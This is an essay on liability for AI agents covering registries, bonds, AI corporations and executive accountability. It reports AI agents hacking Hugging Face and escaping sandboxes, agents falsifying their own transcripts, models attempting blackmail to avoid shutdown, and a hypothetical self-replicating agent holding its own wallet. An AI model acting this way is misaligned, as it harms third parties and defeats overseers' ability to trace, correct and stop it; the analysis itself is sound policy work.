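AI agents have already broken into other people's systems and broken out of the environments meant to contain them. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) distinguishes both from full escape, which he still considered hypothetical in October 2026. In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents ran code on other companies' servers, but the models directing them stayed on OpenAI's computers.

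After a full escape, a model would keep running where its maker could not switch it off. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Anthropic, 2026), Zhou and Freeman warn that small models may be only months away from being able to copy themselves between ordinary internet-connected devices, and that such copies would be hard to shut down. Critics reply that the experiments were simplified and did not show self-replication (The Dispute Index, *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics*, 2026).

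Uncertainty about whose agent did the damage is well documented, at least for short periods. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, five days passed between Hugging Face's announcement of the break-in and OpenAI's report that its own agents were responsible. An agent with no owner is still hypothetical. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, an opinion piece for Fortune, imagines an agent called Lucy that somebody starts in a laboratory or on a teenager's laptop. Lucy opens a cryptocurrency wallet that only it controls and copies itself to a rented server. Lopez, who runs the AI Rights Institute, says that nobody has yet documented such a system but that no current technology would prevent one. The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that none exists, because an ownerless agent could be behind an attack that nobody can trace.

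In October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced an AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make the companies behind AI agents liable when their agents hack into other people's systems. As Lopez points out, such a law works only if there is a company to sue.

The third problem, an owner abroad, is much older than AI. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) lists it among the ordinary reasons why suing the human behind an agent may fail, along with the owner being dead, unable to pay or hard to find. A victim who wins in an American court can seize whatever the owner has in the United States, but needs help from a court in the owner's country to get anything else.

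### Open-weight models

A company most often loses control of a model by publishing its parameters, which is lawful. The company is easy to find and may be rich, but it often doesn't know who has the copies and, unlike a bail surety, has no right to seize them.

People who download a model can also alter it. Arbel and colleagues point to a version of an OpenAI open-weight model from which members of the public had removed most of the safeguards. If such a model harms someone, it is unclear whether the original maker should have to pay.

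Two New York cases about machinery show how courts might divide the responsibility. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastics machine, and a young worker injured his hand. The state's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the design, even if the alteration was foreseeable. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a shop had removed the guard from a meat grinder. The same court held that a manufacturer could still be liable for failing to warn people about using a machine without its guard. A warning would help less with AI, because people who remove a model's safeguards usually know what they are for, and the victim never sees the warning.

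There are good reasons to hold the maker liable anyway. Release is the last moment when anyone controls every copy, so a maker that expects to pay for later harm has a reason to find out first what the model can do without its safeguards. The maker also did the expensive part of the work, since removing safeguards costs far less than training a frontier model. The people who alter models may be anonymous or poor, so victims may get nothing unless the maker pays.

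On the other side, the maker cannot supervise strangers who download its model, and it may earn nothing from them. Outside researchers can examine open-weight models, and small firms can build products on them without depending on a frontier developer. A company that had to answer for every change others made to its models would probably stop publishing them. Users could then switch to models published abroad, whose makers might be harder to sue, leaving victims no better off.

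Limiting liability to dangers already present at release, which would suit an AI version of the Animals Act, is a reasonable compromise here too. The maker should answer for a published model that could break into a hospital's computers as soon as its safeguards were removed, but not if a criminal gang spent months training the model to do it, because the gang supplied the dangerous ability. Whether the danger was present at release would be easier to prove than most facts about AI, because the original parameters are public and an expert could remove the safeguards from a fresh copy and test it.

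Under the European Commission's guidelines on the EU's AI Act, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties, as a rule of thumb, if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. This rule covers regulatory compliance, not liability for damages. It would be a poor guide to who should pay damages because removing a model's safeguards takes far less computing power.

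### Keeping a name attached to an agent

Arbel and colleagues imagine a household that asks its AI assistant to improve a slow internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, which consult other companies' models and a crowd-sourced mapping service. Three months later the FBI visits the household because some agent in the chain had used a defence contractor's network without permission. Several of the agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the one that approved the connection. Arbel and colleagues add that users and makers who fear liability prefer agents that are hard to trace, so they are unlikely to solve this problem unprompted.

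Several organisations are trying to give agents names that others can check. In November 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, took on the Agent Name Service, with support from 11 organisations. The service builds on the Domain Name System, the internet's directory of names such as example.com, and on the certificates that browsers use to verify websites. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025) says that a certificate ties an agent's cryptographic key to a verified identity, such as that of the organisation behind it, and that the issuer can revoke the certificate. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes checking that the agent's identity belongs to a particular domain, that its registration is current, and that whoever is communicating holds the key. The specifications are still drafts.

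From these checks, a victim would learn which domain to investigate, but not whether its owner could pay. A dishonest owner could register the domain under a false name, and a thief could steal the key. Revoking a certificate warns others not to deal with the agent but leaves it running.

Other proposals try to fill some of these gaps. Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben* describes DNSid, which the domain company Identity Digital designed to keep an accountable party traceable even after the domain changes hands. A rival scheme from Elliot Noss, former head of the domain company Tucows, would have an identity service confirm who operates an agent and disclose how it checked. CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* notes that the domain industry has a commercial interest in such schemes. That is no reason to reject them, but companies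 that sell domain names may not want to make them difficult to buy.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a scheme that works like a car's number plate. An agent's owner would register it and receive an identifier that did not reveal the owner's name. The registry would know the name and could disclose it through a legal process if the agent caused harm. The system would also have to track agents that people copy, split or merge, including some that exist for only 20 milliseconds.

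Checking an agent's identity would be optional under this plan. A bank would have good reason to check before opening an account. But Hugging Face never agreed to deal with OpenAI's agents, which worked partly through other people's accounts. If those accounts had carried identity records, the records might have led investigators to the wrong people first.

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would make registration compulsory for agents that consumers authorise to shop, post or manage accounts for them on large platforms. He released a draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted its role in the break-in. DLA Piper's *Senator Warner's discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) explains that these agents and their providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and keep real-time records of what the agents did. Users could revoke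 an agent's authority, and the FTC could deregister providers that broke the rules.

The bill would do little about an agent like Lucy or the ones that attacked Hugging Face, because none of them acts for a consumer. It would cover only platforms with at least 50 million American customers, and Hugging Face has far fewer users. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the bill does not cover an agent that takes over a user's browser and acts as the user. The bill also does not specify who bears the loss when an agent goes beyond its authority.

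Good logs can show how an agent came to act. Arbel and colleagues propose that a main agent give each subordinate a digital token that limits what it can do, such as spending up to $100. Each action would carry a signature, which investigators could trace back through the tokens to the human owner. But a signature only proves which key was used, so if someone stole a key, investigators would trace the thief's actions to the victim. The logs would also have to be kept where the agent could not alter them, because some of OpenAI's agents falsified their own transcripts.

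A cloud provider, which rents out computers, can switch off the machine an agent runs on, which no registry can do. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that agents might have to show identification before renting AI chips. Arbel and colleagues would make businesses verify the agents they deal with, and suggest that businesses that don't might share liability for the harm. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, which would also make some owners abroad easier to name.

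If cloud providers shared liability, victims would have a guarantor that could both pay damages and stop the agent. But providers generally cannot see what their customers' programs are doing, and they might turn away small customers to avoid the risk. An agent could also avoid liable providers by running on hacked computers, on a server in a country with weaker rules, or on its owner's machine.

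### Could an agent be its own security?

If nobody else can be made to pay, the agent's own money might have to do, such as the cryptocurrency stakes proposed in *The Agent Economy*. Suppose an agent has staked S dollars, would gain G from breaking the rules and has a probability p of losing its stake as a result. If it keeps the gain either way, it has a financial reason to behave only when:

pS > G

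If a theft would bring in $1 million and the chance of being caught is 10%, the stake has to be more than $10 million to deter it. The size of the harm doesn't affect that amount. If the theft cost its victims $500 million, a stake of just over $10 million would pay them about 2 cents for each dollar they lost.

One advantage of a stake is that the money stays behind when an agent escapes. If a third party holds it, a court can pay the victims without finding the agent or asking a foreign court for help. The victims still have to show that this agent harmed them. Money in a wallet that only the agent controls, like Lucy's, would not help them, because no court could get at it.

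Arbel and colleagues go further and propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which AI systems would run but identified humans would own. Anything an AI did with the A-corp's digital credentials would count as the company's own act, so the company could not argue that a subordinate had exceeded its instructions. Like AI Frontiers, Arbel and colleagues rely on a court's power to take away the money and computing power an AI needs. They expect this threat to lead the AI managers to follow the law and to give important powers only to other AIs that share their goals.

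This is close to Delaware's plan. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, says the plan would start in a supervised regulatory trial, or "sandbox". Hadfield and colleagues say Argentina's Congress is considering a similar proposal from President Javier Milei.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue more broadly in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that if humans can switch off an AI or take what it has whenever they like, a powerful AI with different goals may do best by attacking first. Humans who expect this have the same reason to strike first, even though conflict would harm both sides. The paper argues that giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue would make peaceful trade worth more to them, so they would have something to lose by attacking. The argument depends on the AI expecting humans to respect those rights in future. It also barely addresses who pays when an AI attacks anyway.

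Lopez argues in Fortune for an AI credit system. AI Rights Institute's *What We Believe and What We Don't Believe* explains the idea by comparing AI systems to people, whose reputations affect whether they can find work, buy insurance or borrow money. The institute thinks reputation and legal liability could similarly restrain AI systems that own themselves. A bad rating could make a business refuse to deal with an agent, but it would not compensate victims, and an agent that could support itself with stolen money would have little need for credit.

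### Doubts about self-owned security

An agent's company might have hardly any money. Arbel and colleagues would give A-corps limited liability, partly to encourage people to use them. They note that courts can "pierce the veil" and make owners pay personally if the company was inadequately funded or a cover for fraud. But one of the cases they cite, *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), shows how hard this can be. A New York taxi owner had split his cabs among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance the law required. A man hit by one of the cabs tried to sue the owner personally. The state's highest court held that carrying only the minimum insurance did not by itself make the owner liable.

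An AI operator could do the same with a thousand agents. Arbel and colleagues think the cost of registering and funding each company would discourage this, but it would do so only if the law required substantial capital. They would also let legislators impose unlimited liability if limited liability worked badly. Requiring more capital or wider liability from the start would be safer where strangers may be harmed, because they cannot check the company's finances beforehand.

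Hadfield and colleagues worry that people could use an agent's legal personality to evade their own liability, and note that existing law can hold humans and companies responsible without it. Hoel and Aguirre want humans to keep control of AI systems, with registration and decision records that people can read in court, so that an AI cannot shield anyone from liability. In the Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari fears successful corporations that lobby and sue with "no human behind" them. A-corps would at least have human owners on record, but they don't solve the case of Lucy, because it has no owner to register it.

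It is also uncertain whether the threat of losing money would deter an AI. Arbel and colleagues say an AI need not feel fear to be deterred, as long as it recognises that it needs resources to pursue its goals. That is plausible for an agent that runs a warehouse for years, but an agent whose task ends in an hour has little use for money after that. An agent that can hack into other computers may also be able to replace whatever a court takes.

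The threat could even make an agent more dangerous. Arbel and colleagues themselves cite experiments in which AI models attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. A paper by the law professor Wulf Kaal, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kaal on Legal Rights for Intelligent Agents* (2026), suggests one way to limit this danger. An agent with a good reputation may accept a temporary pause rather than resist if it can keep its record and resume work later. The prospect of an indefinite pause weakens the incentive to accept and can reverse it. But the more dangerous an agent is, the less willing a regulator will be to promise that it can resume.

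An agent might also behave well only until it had enough money to stop. Arbel and colleagues reply that the law could at least monitor and confiscate the resources it gathered in the meantime. But the agent could move them into cryptocurrency first, and Hadfield and colleagues warn that shutting agents out of ordinary banking could push them toward it.

### Which of the four tests survive

| | Payment | Prevention | Stopping | Accountability |
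| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody can stop the agent | Possible if its maker is liable and can pay | Only before it gets loose | No | Yes, for the decision to build or release it |
| Nobody can tell whose it is | Only from a public or industry fund | Little, because the owner expects to avoid blame | Only if someone finds the machines | No |
| The responsible party is abroad | From a bond or assets within the court's reach | Some, if the party wants to keep doing business there | Only if the machines are within reach or the party cooperates | The party can be named but may refuse to answer |

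Of the ways a guarantor can answer for an agent, payment is the most likely to still work after the agent escapes, provided that somebody has set the money aside beforehand. But a fixed sum may run out. If an unstoppable agent caused $10 million of harm a month, a $100 million bond would be used up in ten months, and the harm would continue.

A person or company can still be held accountable for an agent that is out of reach if someone recorded them as responsible in advance. The maker of an open-weight model, for example, can explain why it published the model and what tests it ran, even if it cannot explain what a stranger's copy did. Prevention has to come before release, because a guarantor cannot threaten an agent that can keep running without its stake, account or owner. Stopping the agent then depends on whoever controls the machines it runs on, so a guarantor can help only if it controls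 some of them.

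## Can one named person take responsibility for an AI?

The record of who answers for an agent could name one person, such as the chief executive of the company that built it. Unlike a company, a person can feel ashamed and go to prison. But one person has far less money than a large company and may know little about what the agent is doing.

### Personal guarantees

Lenders often ask the owner of a small company to guarantee its loans personally. If the company cannot repay, the lender can pursue the owner's own property, which limited liability would otherwise protect. A similar promise could cover harm by an AI agent. Suppose the founder of a small firm in Texas promises to pay for up to $5 million of damage. She has a house worth $800,000, retirement savings of $500,000 and other investments of $700,000. If the agent causes the full $5 million of damage and she goes bankrupt, she will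 normally keep the house and the retirement savings. The victims will get $700,000, or 14% of their losses, and the court will usually cancel the rest of the debt. Even a guarantor with $10 billion could cover only 5% of the losses from a $200 billion disaster.

A guarantee may do more to prevent harm than to compensate for it, because $700,000 matters a great deal to the founder even if it does little for the victims. Some of the best evidence comes from nineteenth-century New England, where bankers could lose their own money if their banks failed. New laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only if the couple married after the laws passed, so otherwise similar bankers had different amounts at stake. The economists Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran found that banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more heavily, were more likely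 to break lending rules and lost more in the depression of the 1870s.

The heads of large companies rarely give such guarantees, and they are well protected against lawsuits. Delaware law lets a company reimburse its directors and officers for damages and legal costs if they acted in good faith and reasonably believed they were serving the company. Directors' and officers' insurance can pay when the company cannot. Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner searched the period from 1980 to 2005 and found 13 cases in which outside directors (those who are not executives) of American public companies had paid damages or legal costs themselves. Executives are more exposed, especially if a court finds that they committed fraud, which these policies generally exclude. The protection helps victims, because an insurer usually has more money than an executive, but it gives the executive less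 personal reason to prevent the harm.

### Rules that make executives answer

Under American food law, a court can convict an executive who did not know that anything was wrong. In the early 1970s, inspectors found signs of rats in two warehouses belonging to Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees. They warned its chief executive, John Park, who relied on his subordinates to deal with the problem. A jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $250. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction by six votes to three.

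Under this "responsible corporate officer" doctrine, executives have a duty to look for violations and fix them, and above all to set up measures to prevent them. They can defend themselves by showing they were powerless to prevent or correct the violation. In an earlier case, the court justified placing this burden on a person "standing in responsible relation to a public danger". That describes the head of a frontier developer quite well. Such a person could not plead ignorance and would find it hard to plead powerlessness while the company could still halt its agents. But the doctrine applies only to offences under particular statutes, so legislators would have to create a similar offence for AI.

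There is little evidence that the doctrine changes conduct, and there seems to be no good study of whether the threat of prison makes food safer. The food-safety lawyer Bill Marler, in *Under U.S. v. Park*, calls the case "seldom used", though it does occasionally lead to prison. Two executives of an egg company received three-month sentences after a salmonella outbreak in 2010 made thousands of people ill.

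Britain's Senior Managers Regime requires banks and other financial firms to record which executive is responsible for each part of the business. It began in 2016, after regulators had struggled to punish senior bankers for the 2008 financial crisis, partly because committees had made the decisions. If a firm breaks a rule, regulators can fine or ban the manager in charge of that area, but they must show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Neither the firm nor its insurer is allowed to pay the manager's fine.

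One case under the regime followed a computer failure at the bank TSB. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new platform, which failed and locked many of them out. The bank's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, had relied on a contractor's assurances without properly checking that the contractor was ready. In 2023 a regulator fined him £81,620. TSB had already been fined £48.65 million and had paid nearly £33 million in compensation. Abarca had to answer publicly for the failure, but the bank compensated the customers.

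When the Prudential Regulation Authority, which helps run the regime, surveyed firms for a 2020 evaluation, about 95% said the regime had improved individual behaviour. However, the firms had a reason to give their own regulator a favourable answer, and the survey had no comparison group. Fines have also been rare. The regime probably makes managers more careful to record why they made a decision, but it is unclear how much harm it prevents.

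### Calls to prosecute the heads of AI companies

The break-ins of 2026 led to demands for personal punishment. Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) wrote in October that ordinary people who hacked websites would face arrest, and that prosecutors should treat the heads of AI companies the same way when their products break the law. He has also proposed a 20-year prison sentence for people who press ahead with developing superintelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders proposes 20 year prison sentence for AI devs*. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Senators Hawley and Murphy's bill on hacking by AI agents includes both criminal and civil liability.

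The economist Dean Baker (2026), in *Like drunk drivers, AI CEOs should be criminally liable*, thinks existing laws are enough if prosecutors are prepared to use them, though he does not expect the current Justice Department to do so. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* disagrees, because existing law requires a human with a guilty mind and an AI cannot supply one. That objection seems right for hacking, since no OpenAI employee appears to have intended the attack on Hugging Face. But Baker's comparison with drunk drivers suggests a better kind of offence. A drunk driver commits a crime by setting off, whether or not he hits anyone, because he has chosen to take the risk. Legislators could similarly make it a crime to keep running a test after a specified alarm.

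In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026) would reserve personal consequences for executives who knowingly put the public at risk. This is fairer than Sanders's rule, which would apparently punish careful and careless executives alike. But it has the same weakness as liability for tame animals, because an executive who avoids reading the safety reports can say he did not know. *Park*'s duty to look for problems is a good answer to that.

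### The responsibility gap

Punishing an executive is fair only if he is to blame, and some philosophers doubt that anyone is to blame for what a learning machine does. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between actions. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from its manual what it will do, so responsibility passes to the operator as long as the machine works as described. If it has a defect, the manufacturer is responsible.

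Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that learns from experience which ground is easy to cross, then one day drives into a hole. The operator on Earth did not steer it there. The programmer can say that the learning method was sound and that the vehicle chose its route using what it had learned on Mars. A lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower raises the same problem when it makes an executive wait half an hour and miss an important meeting. The lift learns by trial and error, so its designer has to allow some mistakes. Matthias concludes that society must either give up these machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or find a way to deal with harm for which nobody can justly take the blame.

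This argument shows that there may be nobody to blame for a particular mistake, but somebody still decided to use a machine that was bound to make some. Matthias replies that statistics, such as a finding that 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly, do not guarantee that a given lift will. But a firm that knowingly sells brakes that fail in one car out of a hundred deserves blame when someone dies, even though it could not have predicted which car would crash. Similarly, nobody at OpenAI needed to foresee an attack on Hugging Face to be at fault. Knowing that agents had got out of their sandboxes and letting the testing continue was enough. The gap is therefore real, but it is narrower than Matthias suggests and covers accidents that happen after everyone has taken proper care.

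Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, considers the responsibility gap illusory because responsibility is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some gaps are welcome. If two patients need the only ventilator, for example, letting a machine choose might spare a doctor a terrible burden. His argument does not apply to the break-ins, because nobody at OpenAI faced a tragic choice that the agents made for them.

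Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, split the problem into four:

- Culpability: nobody deserves blame for the harm.
- Moral accountability: people cannot explain their own decisions to those affected, such as a doctor who cannot tell a patient why an AI system reached its diagnosis.
- Public accountability: officials cannot explain a decision to citizens, perhaps because a private company's system made it.
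- Active responsibility: the people who build or use AI are not aware enough of their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

They point out that large organisations had these problems long before machines could learn, because so many people contribute to each decision. Naming one person could help most with the last three. A named executive would know that prevention was her job and that she would have to explain any failure. Being named would not make her blameworthy for an accident she had taken every reasonable step to prevent.

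### What a promise can create

In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener argues that AI creates too many responsible people. He builds on Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous for the driver to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes them an explanation, and perhaps an apology, because he caused a kind of harm that every driver has a duty to guard against. Kiener calls this obligation to answer for a harm, even without fault, "strict moral answerability".

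If an AI system drives the lorry, then engineers, testers, safety consultants and the owner may all have contributed to the accident. Kiener gives the example of a car whose software speeds up when the fog seems to clear, and whose owner has fitted tyres that grip badly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused a crash alone. Everyone involved must answer for it, but the victims cannot realistically question them all, and Kiener thinks it would be arbitrary and unjust to pick out a few. A volunteer solves this problem by permitting others to hold her answerable. But Kiener may exaggerate the injustice, since he accepts elsewhere in the paper that it may be right to approach first those who contributed most. By that standard, it would hardly be arbitrary to question an executive who approved a test before questioning an engineer who wrote a small part of the software.

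It is more doubtful whether a volunteer can also take on blame. The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a military commander could accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever autonomous weapons did under her command. Kiener has argued that people can make themselves answerable by declaration, but he rejects promises like the commander's because blame depends on fault. Her promise cannot make blame appropriate if she did nothing wrong, and it is unnecessary if she did, since she would deserve blame anyway.

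It seems a person can take on duties for an AI's harms without being to blame for them, and surety law fits this view well. A father who guarantees his daughter's rent owes the landlord money if she does not pay, but nobody thinks he has failed to pay his own rent. A promise can likewise oblige a blameless executive to compensate victims, explain what happened, apologise and try to stop it happening again. Such a promise can also lead to blame indirectly. If she promises to review the AI agents' logs every week and does not, she is at fault for breaking that promise, even if nobody else would have had a duty to read them.

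Not just anyone can make such a promise. A stranger who claimed responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face could not explain it, and the victims might find the offer insulting. Much the same problem would arise if a company hired a well-known figure to take responsibility for systems he had never worked on.

### The moral crumple zone

Naming someone can also protect the people who had more control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the human nearest an automated system may absorb the blame when it fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. This can protect the technology and the people who designed and managed it.

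During the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were helping to cool the reactor. Within two weeks, a newspaper ran a headline blaming the accident "primarily on human error". But a valve had jammed open, and the control room had no direct indicator of an important water level. The operators had to infer that level from another tank, and they were misled because that tank stayed full. The plant's managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the accident started, but had kept the reactor running.

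The person who gets blamed when an automated system fails may deserve some of the blame. When one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, although it had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during self-driving tests and had given her the tedious job of monitoring a car that rarely required her to intervene.

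AI agents could easily put people in the same position. A company might require an employee to approve each of an agent's actions, then give him thousands to approve in a day. He would soon approve them without reading them, and his name would be on the approval of the action that caused the damage. At OpenAI, the people most likely to become the crumple zone would have been the on-call responders who advised in June that there was no need to stop the test. They made a mistake, but other people had designed the sandbox and trained the prototype to be persistent.

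### When naming someone is fair

To take responsibility for an AI, a named person first needs to know how it is behaving. Nobody can predict everything an agent will do, but the person must see the test results and alarms, have the time and training to understand them, and be able to question the staff. OpenAI's warnings reached different people in May and June. It would have been unfair to make either group answer for the whole attack, but reasonable to name an executive to whom both groups had to report.

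The person also needs the authority to stop the agent without asking permission from someone whose bonus depends on keeping it running. The company should not be able to fire her for using that authority. A regulator could run a drill to test whether she can stop the agent, as it could to test a rule requiring developers to produce their agents on demand. She can fairly answer for the decision to release a model, but not for failing to stop a copy she cannot reach.

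The guarantor's own money will not be enough. Finding out what OpenAI's agents had done took millions of dollars' worth of computing, so without the company's staff and budget she could not even explain an incident, let alone compensate the victims. The company should therefore pay the damages and her legal costs. As in British banking, it should not be allowed to pay a penalty imposed on her for her own failures. That penalty would be small for the company but large enough to matter to her.

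The named person should accept the role in writing before training starts. If she resigns, she should still have to explain what happened while she was in charge, and the company should have to name a successor before it continues. Otherwise an executive who saw a disaster coming could avoid answering for it by resigning first.

If nobody who understands the risks will accept the role, a regulator could refuse to let the run begin, much as a defendant stays in jail when nobody will stand surety for him. A developer might get round this by paying a junior manager generously to sign. British regulators approve senior managers before they start work. An AI regulator would need to do the same, checking what the person knows and has the power to do.
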